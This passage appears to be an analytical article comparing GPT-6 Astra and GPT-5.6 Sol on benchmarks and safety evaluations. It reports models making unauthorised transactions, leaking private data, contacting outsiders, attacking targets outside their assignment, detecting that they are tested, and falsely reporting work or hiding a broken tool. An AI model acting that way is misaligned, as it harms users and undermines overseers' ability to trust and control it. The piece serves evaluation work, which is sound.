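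GPT-6 Astra would probably beat GPT-5.4 on *CL-bench Life* and GPT-5.5 on *VibeLifeBench*, because it is a newer model and did much better than Sol on Artificial Analysis's test of office projects that last several weeks. How much better it would do on either test is unknown.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 on other tests

GPT-6 Astra beats GPT-5.6 by less than a point on LifeVal, but the difference between them is often larger elsewhere.

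| Test | What it covers | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Who ran it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General index, version 4.3 | A mixture of 11 measures | 53 | 47 | Artificial Analysis |
| AutomationBench-AA | Business workflows | 69% | 60% | Artificial Analysis |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 31% | 27% | Artificial Analysis |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Work from 44 occupations | About 45 Elo points lower | – | Artificial Analysis |
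| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% | 65.7% | OpenAI |
| Agents' Last Exam | Computer use | 59.3% | 53.6% | OpenAI |
| BrowseComp | Finding information on the web | 91.5% | 90.4% | OpenAI |

The general index shows how a near tie can come from the choice of tests. When Astra came out, it scored 61.2 on the index and Sol scored 60.9. Artificial Analysis revised the index the next day, and Astra's lead grew to 4 points, then to 6 after another revision. Both models' scores fell because the new tests were harder, so scores from different versions can't be compared.

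The tests that Artificial Analysis dropped include GPQA Diamond, a science exam on which OpenAI reports 96.0% for Astra and 94.6% for Sol. Scores that close to 100% leave little room for a gap between the models. The new tests include Terminal-Bench 4.0, which involves complex work on a computer's command line. Artificial Analysis measured 59.1% for Astra and 39.9% for Sol on that test.

Grading errors may put a similar ceiling on LifeVal scores. Alternatively, Astra may gain points through its greater skill with computers but lose them through its greater caution. Scores for each task would help distinguish these explanations.

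But Astra trails Sol by 45 points on GDPval-AA, which uses the chess rating system Elo, where a difference in points corresponds to a chance of winning. By the usual formula, a judge would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Artificial Analysis also found that Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol. Astra may stop too early on some tasks, which would fit OpenAI's finding that it leaves more actions unfinished on LifeVal.

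### Harmful actions and false claims

OpenAI measures harmful actions during computer use separately from LifeVal. For the system card, it gave models tasks in simulated email, messaging, sales and other workplace applications. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, but every task had a safe solution. The table shows how often each model caused particular kinds of harm, with and without a policy that tells the model when to ask for the user's approval. Users get the policy by default.

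| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Leaks of private data | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |

Astra is clearly safer than Sol on these tasks, but its advantage is smaller with the policy, which is the form people use. Sol caused harm more than five times as often as Astra without the policy and less than three times as often with it. The policy did not reduce Astra's leaks of private data, which matters for errands that involve medical records or proof of address.

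A model may also misbehave less in a test than in real use if it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which examined Astra for OpenAI, found signs of this detection in 41.1% of Astra's samples at xhigh effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

Clear limits seem to help keep Astra within its assignment. In simulated hacking exercises by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. These exercises have little in common with booking a flight, but a user can easily add an instruction such as "don't contact anyone without asking me".

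OpenAI has published measures of false claims, but none directly concerns errands. On the launch page, misleading claims by the model about its own capabilities fell from 12.2% for Sol to 4.2% for Astra. In the system card, false reports about coding work were four times as common with Sol as with Astra, and in a test with a broken search tool, Sol failed to report the problem ten times as often. Artificial Analysis provides some independent support. On its knowledge test, Astra's hallucination rate was still high at 51%, but well below Sol's 92%. This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

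LifeVal's average probably captures little of this, because its graders check only for completion and cheating. A model could find three suitable nannies, send the family's medical details to all of them, and still get full marks if the rubric didn't mention privacy. A model that falsely said it had submitted a form would lose no more points than one that admitted it hadn't.

Other tests penalise harm more heavily than LifeVal does. *VibeLifeBench* gives its safety checks the largest weights, and AutomationBench-AA gives a task zero if the model breaks any of its rules. If LifeVal gave zero to any task in which the model did harm, and harmful actions were as common as in OpenAI's workplace test with the approval policy, GPT-5.6's score would fall from 80.0% to about 73.6% and GPT-6 Astra's from 80.6% to about 78.2%. Harm should be much less common in ordinary errands than in tasks designed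 to cause it, but even at a tenth of those rates, Astra's lead would grow from 0.6 points to about 1.0.
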